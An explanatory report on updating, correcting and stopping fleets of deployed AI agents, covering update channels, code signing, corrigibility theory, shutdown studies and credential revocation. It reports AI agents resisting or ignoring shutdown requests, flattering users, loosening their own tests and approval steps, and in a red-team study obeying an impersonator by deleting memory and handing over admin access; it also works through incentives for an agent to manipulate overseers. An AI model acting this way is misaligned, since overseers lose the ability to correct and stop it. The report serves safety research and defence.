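# Central Control of Updates to Deployed AI Agents as a Safety Mechanism and a Single Point of Failure

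## What can a central source change in a deployed agent?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act through tools, accounts or machines, for example by opening files, sending messages, running programs or paying bills. A company that uses agents usually runs a fleet of many copies that depend on the same organisation and servers, the central source, for the model, the text that guides it or the access rights that let it act. Whoever runs the central source can change all the copies after deployment. This power is a safety mechanism because it lets people repair or stop agents that behave badly, but it also concentrates risk, since a thief who gains it or an operator who makes a mistake with it can affect all the copies too.

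What a central source can change in a deployed agent depends on which parts of the agent it holds. At a hypothetical furniture wholesaler, each of 300 clerks has an agent on her laptop that reads suppliers' invoices, compares them with the orders and prepares the payments. The agent program runs on the laptop and calls a model that runs on the model developer's servers.

### The layers of an agent

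The lowest layer of an agent is its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. The weights of the wholesaler's agent are on the developer's servers, and only the developer can change them. Suppose the developer puts a retrained model into service. The agent now reads smudged scans correctly, but it also acts more readily on notes in the margin of an invoice ("please pay to our new account"). Nothing on the laptops has changed, so the clerks notice only that some results differ. Even the developer cannot identify such a change by reading the weights. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) compares the layers of an agent by how easily people can inspect a change and undo it. Both are easy with a text file, because reviewers can compare versions line by line and restore the old one. With weights, they can do little more than keep earlier copies and test behaviour.

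Instructions are text that the agent is set up to follow, such as a system prompt (standing text placed before every request), a skill file or a fetched task list. Several parties write them, and *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes a chain of command in which the model's developer ranks above the organisation that deploys it, and that organisation above the user. At the wholesaler, the finance manager changes "flag any invoice over €5,000" to "flag any invoice over €2,000". A clerk who knows where to look can read the new instruction, but the agent may not follow it, because an instruction influences the model's output without any program enforcing it.

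The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tools and stores its settings. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, include persistent instructions and permission rules among its eight components, but this section treats those two separately because different people often control them. Gertler and colleagues cite a test on 50 mobile-app programming tasks in which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They also cite a security evaluation in which OpenAI's models became more than a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside the test's scope when OpenAI ran them with its production harness and system prompt. That ratio comes from one evaluation, but it shows that people can change dangerous behaviour a great deal without changing the weights. In the wholesaler's case, a new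 version of the program adds a tool that opens web links in invoices. The clerk gets the new version the next time she starts the agent, and may see only a changed version number.

Permissions are the credentials and access rights that let an agent act on other systems. Some are rules in the harness on the laptop, and others are keys that an outside system checks. How well a central change works depends on which kind it alters. If the wholesaler's administrator adds a local rule against payments, a clerk who tampers with the program can get round it, but if the administrator cancels the agent's key at the bank, the bank will refuse every payment the agent prepares. An administrator can also turn a key into a lease by giving it an expiry date, so that the permission lapses unless someone renews it.

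An agent may also change some of this itself. Gertler and colleagues note that advanced coding agents already write parts of their own harness. They describe a hypothetical sequence in which an agent loosens a test, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then turns off the approval step for that tool. The central source's record of what it sent may then no longer match what is running.

### Three deployments

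| | Model and agent hosted by the developer | Local agent that calls a hosted model | Open-weight model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | On the developer's servers; the developer changes them | On the developer's servers; the developer changes them | On the user's disk; the user changes them |
| Instructions | On the developer's servers; developer and customer write them | In local files and in text the program fetches; developer, employer and user write them | In local files; the user writes them |
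| Harness | On the developer's servers | On the user's machine; the developer supplies updates | On the user's machine; its author may offer updates |
| Permissions | Platform settings, and keys that outside systems check | Local rules, and keys that outside systems check | Local rules, and keys that outside systems check |
| What the user sees | Mostly changed behaviour | Version numbers and some approval requests | Every change, since the user makes or installs it |
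| What "central control" means | Changing the agent directly | Changing the model directly, and the rest through a machine someone else holds | Granting or refusing access from outside |

OpenAI's Agents API, a service for building hosted agents, comes close to complete central control. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company manages the harness and hosts sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) on its own servers. A customer can replace an agent's tools mid-session, and most of the new tools take effect at the next call to the model. OpenAI's automatic monitoring can also stop a conversation with its GPT-6 Astra model for review.

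Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is like the wholesaler's agent in that it runs on the user's machine and calls a model elsewhere. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* explains how an employer can change the settings of every copy from one web console. Only people with an Owner role can edit them. Some changes, such as those to hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments), bring up a dialog asking for the user's approval, and the program exits if the user refuses. Changes to the instruction text or the model need no approval. Anthropic's reason for exempting instruction text is that the program doesn't execute it as a command, and the harness still checks permissions when the model acts on it. That is reasonable if the permissions are tight. But at the wholesaler, where the agent may already prepare payments, a new sentence about which account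 to pay could do more damage than many shell commands, and no dialog would appear. When the agent runs unattended, nobody is there to approve changes, so the program applies even the sensitive settings for that run without asking.

The employer's control is also weaker than it looks from the console. Anthropic describes these settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a laptop that the employer does not manage, a user can bypass them without administrator rights, and the program skips them altogether if the user points it at another company's model service.

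When an agent runs on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer, the user holds every part of the agent. *SIA* (2026) breaks one such agent down into the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a fixed system prompt, and some Python code that passes the model's requests to tools. All of it can run on hardware that OpenAI has no access to. OpenAI can publish a better version, but it cannot make anyone install it or recall copies already downloaded. The only remaining check is refusal by outsiders, such as the bank in the wholesaler's case.

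### The model behind an unchanged name

A program calls a hosted model by name, and the customer may know nothing else about the model. *KBF* (2026), a study of how to audit such services, starts from the fact that users cannot directly verify which model serves them.

Some model names are designed to point to newer versions over time. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to a model currently used in ChatGPT, and *Chat Latest* states that the underlying version "will be regularly updated". OpenAI updated it in June, August and October 2026 under the same name. Google also has "latest" names, which it switches to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. It says its stable names "usually don't change". In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic makes the firmer promise that each current model name refers to one fixed set of weights. The software around those weights, including the safety classifiers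 and the router that directs requests, can still change and slightly alter behaviour. Larger shifts are also possible with fixed weights. In September 2026 OpenAI repaired a fault in how two of its models received images, kept both names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their tests. A provider can also withdraw a model entirely. Requests for a model that Google has retired typically return an error.

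*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model behind a stable name can change without anyone breaking a promise, and that halfway through a gradual rollout a single name covers two models. Customers can test for a swap from outside, with mixed success. When Qin and colleagues put 24 questions about governance to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, models from rival companies, the answers were identical, so that test could not have told them apart. The method in *KBF* does better. In simulations, it caught 95% of cases in which a reseller had diverted as little as 15% of requests to another model. It compares the suspect service with the official one, which suits it to detecting dishonest resellers, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that unofficial resellers do switch models without notice. But if the developer changes the model, the official service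 changes too and can't serve as the reference.

### How a change travels

The update channel is the full path a change takes from its author to a running agent. For a hosted layer, this path is short because the developer changes something on a server and the next request uses the new version. For anything on the user's machine, either a server pushes the change to the machine or the machine pulls it.

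In pull delivery, each copy checks the central source for changes at intervals, as Claude Code does for its central settings at startup and then every hour. If the wholesaler's manager saves the new €2,000 limit at nine o'clock, every running laptop should have it by about ten, after an average wait of half an hour if the polling times are spread evenly. A laptop that is switched off gets the change when it next starts and connects. In push delivery, the centre starts the exchange, as when the employer's device-management system places a settings file on each laptop. Anthropic considers this the stronger method for managed devices, since the operating system can protect the file from the user. It also means that somebody has administrative power over all 300 laptops through the device-management system.

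New versions of Anthropic's Claude Code install in the background but take effect at the next start, so a session left open for weeks can lag behind a rollout. Users can also choose a channel that runs about a week behind, or turn automatic updates off.

The receiver also needs some way to know that an update is genuine. Code signing provides it:

1. The developer runs the update through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one character of the file gives a different number, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one.
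2. The developer combines the hash with a private key, a secret number, to produce a signature.
3. The developer publishes the update and the signature. The matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them, has to reach the receiver by a route that the receiver trusts.
4. The receiver hashes the file that arrived and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. If they do not match, the receiver rejects the file.

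The developer computes *s* = Sign(*private key*, *H*(*update*)), and the receiver installs the file only if Verify(*public key*, *H*(*file received*), *s*) is true.

For Claude Code, Anthropic lists the hashes of all the program files in a release in one document and signs it, so a single signature covers every file. Linux package managers check signatures automatically, but people who download the program directly must check them by hand. A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key approved exactly this file, but not that they were entitled to the key or that the update is good. The signature also covers only the program files. The retrained model never reaches the wholesaler's laptops, so they have no file to check. The central settings rely on the security of the connection, and Anthropic warns that someone who intercepts the traffic can alter them.

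### What makes an agent correctable

For safety purposes, an agent is correctable if a change to it reaches every copy, arrives in time, and has the intended effect, and if only an entitled party can make that change.

Suppose the wholesaler discovers that its agents are paying forged invoices. If it sends a new instruction that reaches only 290 laptops, the agents on the other ten will keep paying. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, sees this as the typical difficulty with agents, because many actors share control over them and stopping the activity at one point may leave it running at another. An hour's delay in delivering the instruction is harmless if the clerks release payments once a day, but far too long if the agent makes payments every minute.

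A central source can confirm that an update was delivered more easily than it can judge the update's effect. In a small experiment, Tallam gave an agent a description of itself as decisive and sparing with caveats, let it build up memories under that description, and then restored the original cautious text. Tallam scored how strongly the agent's answers showed the decisive manner. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 under the new description and fell only to 5.4 after the original was restored, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. The test used one family of models and five tasks, so the exact fraction means little, but the result shows that a correction can be delivered in full without fully reversing the change in behaviour.

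The entitlement test covers who can make the change and whether they have the right to make it. At the wholesaler, the finance manager might be entitled to change the payment limit and the developer to change the model. Perez's own account of stopping also covers what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts, which are questions about when to use the power. The four tests cover only whether the power works.

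### Three ways for a single point to fail

A single point of failure is a component whose failure brings down or corrupts everything that depends on it. For example, if 300 laptops accept any update signed with a particular key, that key is a single point of failure, no matter how many servers distribute the updates.

Central control can fail by theft, when someone who is not entitled to the central source gains control of it. A thief in the wholesaler's console could add one sentence about where to send payments. Every copy would promptly receive the sentence, and it would work as the thief intended. Only the entitlement test fails, and good results on the other three tests make the damage worse. Central control can also fail by capture, when it passes to someone who uses it for ends that the people depending on it did not accept. Capture has the same effect as theft but may not involve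 a stolen key.

An authorized person can introduce an error by mistake. Suppose a finance manager means to set the threshold for flagging invoices at €2,000 but types €20. By ten o'clock, 300 agents are flagging nearly every invoice the company receives. Checking the update's signature would not catch the error, because the update really did come from someone authorized to make it.

During an outage, the central source is down or unreachable, so no updates, including corrections, can get through. An agent whose model is hosted there stops working. For the parts that run on the laptop, the designers have to choose in advance whether the agent stops when it cannot reach the centre (failing closed) or continues with the last settings it received (failing open).

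## Does a change sent from the centre correct the agent's behaviour?

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and about five days later OpenAI had restored the old one. The fault and its correction both came through OpenAI's central control of updates, and the company's two published accounts of the episode describe each fairly exactly.

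### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. The model answers many prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April version, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and tried to improve how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and the ratings passed that preference on to the model. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

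OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Their approval was weak evidence that the update was sound, because its fault was that the model pleased people too much. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its launch tests measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and launched the update.

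The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Staff watched usage and users' feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version of the model, which took around 24 hours because a faster switch might have caused new problems. The faulty version was fully in service for about two days before any correction, and for about four before the old version had replaced it everywhere. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

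The rollback reached every copy, worked, and came from the party entitled to make it, so it passed three of the four tests of correctability. The fourth test is speed. Four days may be fast enough to correct flattery, but it is far too slow for correcting agents that prepare payments.

A rollback is also the easiest kind of correction, because people have already seen how the old version behaves. It cannot fix a fault that every earlier version shares. For that, the developer has to train a new version, by the same sort of process that produced the sycophancy. Catching the fault before launch takes less work, and OpenAI promised after the episode to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release. In September 2026 it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

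### A sentence in a system prompt

Anthropic had to make three corrections to Claude Code in April 2026. The most instructive concerned a limit on response length. The new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so Anthropic instructed it in the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company shipped the instruction on 16 April after several weeks of internal testing in which no test results got worse.

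Users were already complaining that Claude Code had become less capable. While investigating, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests than before and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. On one test, both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6 scored 3% lower with an instruction about the length of the text than without it. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Because the test compared each model with and without the line, the 3% also measures the effect of the correction. That is a small difference on one test, but it was in the quality of the code, which the instruction was not about.

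The other two faults lasted longer. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen. Users could change the setting back, but most kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the decision only after 34 days. On 26 March it shipped an efficiency measure with a bug that made the agent discard its earlier reasoning at every turn, so that it seemed forgetful. Anthropic took 15 days to fix the bug. The three changes affected different users at different times, and the complaints at first looked like ordinary grumbling. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems.

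The reasoning bug shows that ordinary software patches go wrong too. It had passed human and automated code review and several layers of testing. But once the engineers found the faulty code, they could explain exactly why the agent forgot things and why the repair would stop it. Nobody can yet trace how a word limit causes damage inside a model in that way. Anthropic found the damage by deleting lines and measuring again.

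### Why a repair to a model is hard to predict

Retraining an agent to correct a fault may fix it in situations that resemble the training examples but not in others, or may change behaviour that nobody meant to touch. The examples are only a sample of what the agent will meet, and retraining adjusts a huge number of weights together, with the same weights serving every task. By contrast, a programmer who corrects a payment rule changes a few lines of code, leaves the rest of the program as it was, and can look up which other parts use those lines.

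There is good experimental evidence that a repair can be partial. Researchers have known since 2025 that a model trained on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three proposed remedies in *Conditional misalignment*. In the experiment closest to what a developer would do after discovering a fault, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then retrained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The retrained models could pass the standard test questions, but they gave bad answers again when a prompt contained a cue from the original training, such as a request to write the answer as Python code.

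Dubiński and colleagues also mixed the insecure code with good conversations from the start. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of the ordinary questions. With the Python cue in the system prompt, the figure was 25.0%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were at most 2.1% without the cue and 43.3% with it.

The cue can be harmless in itself. In another experiment, the training set consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. After training on a set with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no bad answers when asked how to make a quick buck. It gave bad answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time in response to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. Tests that didn't mention fish or the sea would have missed this behaviour.

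These researchers planted the faults themselves, on a small scale, and a real developer's training data is far more varied. The remedies also made bad answers less frequent when the cue was present, so they were worth applying. But the results give reason to doubt that a model has been corrected just because it passes a test. If the developer of the wholesaler's agent retrains it to reject forged invoices, the agent may reject every forgery in the test set and still pay one that resembles something in its older training data.

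Side effects are harder to study because researchers have to specify what a test should look for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that removes this requirement. The original and altered models answer the same prompts, and a language model proposes a one-sentence description of how their answers differ. A second language model then scores how well each of a fresh set of answers fits the description, without being told which model wrote it. If the scores don't reliably distinguish the two models, the method discards the description. To check the method, the researchers used an added instruction to give a model one of 36 personalities, and the method identified the personality in every run.

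They then applied it to real alterations, including a knowledge edit, which rewrites particular facts stored in a model. The method found reliable differences in about 41 of 135 categories of attitude and personality, most of which one would not expect an edit of facts to affect. The differences were faint. On average, a description ranked a pair of answers correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining a model on another model's written reasoning, a much larger change, produced differences in 108 of the 135 categories. So a narrower change has narrower effects, but they still extend well beyond its target.

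Training can also teach an agent a vaguer rule than the operator intended. Qin and colleagues report that when they taught agents to refuse something, the agents became more cautious in general instead of learning the operator's specific rule. This happened in both small open models and leading commercial ones. The wholesaler might want an agent that never pays a new account without a phone call and get one that hesitates over every invoice. Qin and colleagues conclude that software outside the model should enforce the limits on an agent by checking its actions.

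### Does the agent have to cooperate?

A developer that hosts a model can replace it or switch it off without the model's cooperation, as OpenAI did when it replaced GPT-4o and Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5 from everyone in June 2026. Cooperation matters when the correction arrives as text that the agent is supposed to act on, or when the agent has enough access to interfere with the correction, as a coding agent that edits its own harness may have.

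Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the standard definition of an agent that does not get in the way. A corrigible agent meets at least these conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the damage.
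4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other agents.

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on, since it can't achieve the goal once it is stopped. Soares and colleagues proved that rewarding the agent for shutting down when someone presses a button causes problems if the reward is too small or too large. If it is too small, the agent still has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed, and if it is too large, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed.

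Suppose an agent expects 10 points from finishing its work or *c* points from shutting down on request, and sees a 50% chance that staff will press the shutdown button. It could talk them out of pressing, which would cut that chance to 10%, but the effort would reduce the value of its finished work to 9 points. Leaving the staff alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c*, and talking to them is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, so the agent does better by manipulating them whenever *c* is below 7.75. If the same effort could instead provoke the staff into pressing, with a 90% chance of success, that would be worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c*, which beats leaving them alone whenever *c* is above 10.25. The less effort manipulation takes, the closer both limits move to 10. When *c* is exactly 10, the agent gains nothing from influencing the button either way, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button, which the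 third condition requires. Soares and colleagues examined several proposals of this kind, and none met all their requirements.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models an agent with no goal of its own to protect. The agent tries to do what is best for a human overseer but is unsure what that is, so it can learn from her decision to switch it off. It moves first, and can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the overseer to decide.

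Suppose the proposed action is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and stopping is worth 0. An overseer who always decides correctly allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that deferring to a perfectly rational overseer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either way.

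Real overseers make mistakes. If this one decides wrongly with probability *e*, whatever the action, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*:

value of deferring = 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 6 − 14*e*

This falls below the value of stopping at *e* = 3/7, or about 43%. An overseer that bad is barely better than a coin toss, and the agent would respond by switching itself off, which is safe. But the agent only makes that choice because it expects the action to do harm on average. When it expects the action to do good, it gives up on a poor overseer by acting without her. The same payoffs with different beliefs give the following results:

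| Agent's belief that the action is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of deferring | Error rate above which it stops deferring | What it does then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% | Acts without asking |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% | Acts without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% | Acts without asking |

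A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the overseer errs mostly when little is at stake, which makes deferring more attractive. They also point out that an agent should not always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not obey if the child presses a big red button.

The result rests on strong assumptions. The agent has to aim at the overseer's good, describe its plan truthfully and know roughly how often she errs. Waiting for her decision must not make the outcome worse. Above all, her decision has to depend on whether the action is really good for her. If she decided at random, deferring would never beat the better of the other two options.

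The last row of the table shows why many critics concentrate on overconfidence. An agent that is 99% sure its actions are good will override an overseer who errs one time in twenty. If its actions are in fact good only 60% of the time, it will do harm on average while still calculating that it is right. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts earlier work by Carey showing that an agent with wrong starting beliefs about human values or human rationality can stay incorrigible inside the framework meant to prevent it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that an agent with an imperfect human overseer will keep its off-switch only if it has some uncertainty. But too much uncertainty makes the agent useless, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out. If the wholesaler's 300 agents asked about every invoice, they would save the clerks little work.

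The result can also fail because of what the agent knows or can learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that an agent with another way to learn what the overseer wants might disable the switch, find out, and then decide whether to shut down. Garber and colleagues extended the game to cases in which the agent and the overseer each see things the other doesn't. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), they showed that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. This worry is realistic because an agent that has read 10,000 invoices will often know something its overseer doesn't.

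Soares and colleagues had raised a deeper objection a year before the game appeared. An uncertain agent learns what people want by a method its programmers wrote, and that method may be wrong. They imagine an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Its programmers assume they can complain if it misbehaves. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist being turned off, because their complaint is about its method and the method gives that complaint no weight.

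One way to avoid this problem is to stop relying on uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi ranks the agent's goals in strict order and proves that a small set of them guarantees corrigibility in a version of Garber's game. The proof gives designers a target, but today's agents run on language models, which developers shape by training on examples and rewards, not by writing in a ranked list of goals.

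For the same reason, it's unclear how far the pessimistic arguments apply. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes, and not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad's counterexample is his dog, which would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when asked. Training might give an agent a similar conditional preference. Paul Christiano, an early developer of training from human feedback, has argued that rewarding an agent for deferring and penalising it for avoiding shutdown could plausibly make corrigibility stable.

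Some models have resisted shutdown or modification in tests, but Thorstad does not think this evidence supports the largest fears. In the most thorough study he reviews, the resistance that continued despite explicit instructions came mainly from one of thirteen models, and researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated it in three leading models by making the instructions clearer. He is right that none of this predicts a catastrophe. But an operator who needs to stop a fleet of agents still has reason to worry if the instruction to stop works only when it is worded well.

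### Obeying the wrong person

An agent that always obeys is not safe either. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents, each with an email account, access to a chat server and its own virtual machine. One researcher kept asking an agent called Ash for other people's private information. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris", but Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused again.

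The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from there, and it judged who was speaking by the name and tone. It complied with a request to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and handed over administrative access. This change passed three of the four tests of correctability and failed the one about who is entitled to make it.

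Another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules in an online document that the researcher could keep editing. Later edits led Ash to try to shut down other agents and to remove people from the chat server. Ash in effect had a second central source of instructions, which its owner did not control.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, so their few successful attempts show what can happen but not how often, and the agents also refused several others. The study does reveal a weakness in how people might test for corrigibility. An agent that obeys everybody will pass any test in which the rightful owner gives the order. For example, after a different researcher had pressured Ash into agreeing to leave its own server, the real Chris told it to stay and it obeyed him at once, which looks like good behaviour when seen alone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls an agent that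 obeys everybody submissive rather than corrigible, and treats the design of agents that defer only to legitimate authority as an unsolved problem.

Designers of older machines also have to choose who can stop them. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and lay trapped for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past the stop button. He died ten days later. Anyone can press that button, even for no reason, and a sudden halt can injure riders. Letting anyone stop an escalator is still clearly the right choice, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that runs a company's payments, because a rival or a blackmailer could gain from stopping it.

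*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured both failures in seven current models. On one set of computing tasks, it recorded how often each model failed to stop when it got a genuine request with no proof of who had sent it. It also counted how many of 32 unauthorised requests each model obeyed.

| Model | Did not stop for a genuine request | Stopped for an unauthorised request |
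|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Thirty-two requests is a small sample, but the pattern is clear enough. Apart from DeepSeek's model, the models that reliably stopped for the right person also stopped fairly often for the wrong one. This would happen if the models could not tell the two apart and differed mainly in how suspicious they are.

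Proof of origin helps a good deal, but agents sometimes ignore requests they have verified. When the models could check a cryptographic signature on the request, Fable 5's failures on these tasks fell from 23.0% to zero and Qwen's from 47.5% to 11.7%, although DeepSeek's rose slightly, from 6.7% to 8.5%. In a further test on recordings of real programming work, models failed to stop only 1.4% of the time, but in 61% of those failures the agent had already confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of the agents cited unfinished work. Biyani and colleagues found that in 77% of the failures in the runs without signatures, the agent carried on with its task without objecting. An operator who waits for an agent to refuse would miss most of these cases, which is a strong reason to have a way of stopping it that does not depend on its reply, such as cancelling its keys.

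## How fast can permissions be withdrawn, and what happens when the central source is unreachable?

The wholesaler's administrator can stop an agent's payments by cancelling its key at the bank. This works even if someone has persuaded the agent to ignore orders to stop, because the bank's computer refuses the payments and the agent does not control that computer.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling agents this way in general. In its reference design, a small program called a sidecar runs next to each agent and intercepts all its requests to tools, files, other agents and outside services. The sidecar allows a request, strips out sensitive parts, blocks it or asks the user, following rules from a central policy server that the agent cannot reach. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues argue that if an agent enforces its own rules,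 anyone who manipulates the agent can also bypass those rules. The design works only if all the agent's traffic passes through the sidecar. Fixed rules also can't stop an agent from sharing too much with an approved service, though they can keep it away from unapproved ones.

### What survives a cancelled key

Suppose the administrator cancels the key on a Wednesday. By then the agent may have started sub-agents to chase missing invoices, each with a credential derived from the agent's own. It may have put jobs in a queue that another machine will process overnight. The bank may have accepted a payment scheduled for Friday, and may not check the key again before paying.

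In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe three signals that administrators tend to take as proof that an agent has stopped. An acknowledged cancellation shows that a service received the request, but MCP and A2A, two common agent protocols, guarantee only an attempt to cancel. A process exit shows only that one process has ended. Revoking a token (a digital pass that a program shows to a service) invalidates that token, but perhaps not others derived from it. Even when all three signals are present, a queued message on another machine can still turn a reservation into a payment.

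Many services accept a token until it expires, without checking with the issuer again. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation "largely unsolved" in the worst case, where agents pass tokens down a chain and services check them offline. It recommends limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. Even if the revocation never arrives, an agent that makes one payment a second can make only 20 payments with a credential that is good for 20 uses, but 900 with one that lasts 15 minutes.

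### Delivered but not enforced

A revocation can also get stuck on the way. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide its journey into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer queues a notice.
3. A receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. The gateways, which are checkpoints in front of the agent's tools, start refusing.
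6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period of observation.

Liu and colleagues built a test system of 16 cloud servers in which eight gateways guarded a file store and a database. Two receivers each forwarded revocation notices to four of the gateways. The researchers then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every notice, so the issuer had good reason to think the revocation had worked. In every round, 112 of 225 calls took effect, and these were exactly the calls assigned to the four gateways that had not received the notices. The proportion follows from the layout of the test, so it does not estimate how often such failures happen in practice.

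A repeat of the experiment used a live agent that chose each step after seeing the result of the last. When the notices reached the gateways, the gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the notices stopped at the receiver, the agent made 344 more calls and changed the files or the database 145 times. In eight constructed cases, treating a stored notice as proof of success gave seven false reports of success, and relying on the gateways' confirmations still gave five. An administrator should therefore wait for the gateways to confirm, and then check the file store or the bank account for further changes.

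### Leases renewed by heartbeat

A lease avoids the delivery problem because nothing has to arrive for the permission to end. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, applies the idea to a parent agent and its sub-agents. The parent regularly issues a signed message, the heartbeat, and a sub-agent's credential works only together with a recent one. (On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, "heartbeat" means something else, a routine by which agents fetch new instructions.) With the recommended settings, the protocol works like this:

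1. When the parent creates a sub-agent, it derives a key for it and issues a credential tied to the parent's own heartbeat key. The services that the sub-agent will use store the public half of the heartbeat key.
2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs the number of the current ten-second period and sends the result to its sub-agents.
3. When a sub-agent contacts a service, the service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs that number together with its latest heartbeat.
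4. The service checks by its own clock that the heartbeat is at most three periods old. It also checks both signatures and confirms that the heartbeat came from the right parent.
5. To cut off all the sub-agents, the operator stops the parent. To cut off one, the parent stops sending it heartbeats.

The service needs only a stored key and a clock, so it can do all this while disconnected from everything else. Deochake proves a limit on how long a sub-agent can keep working after its parent stops:

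run-on time ≤ maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error

With a maximum age of 30 seconds and an interval of 10 seconds, a heartbeat can remain valid for up to 40 seconds, plus any clock error. The extra 10 seconds come from counting age in whole periods. A heartbeat from period 100 is still valid throughout period 103, which ends 40 seconds after period 100 began.

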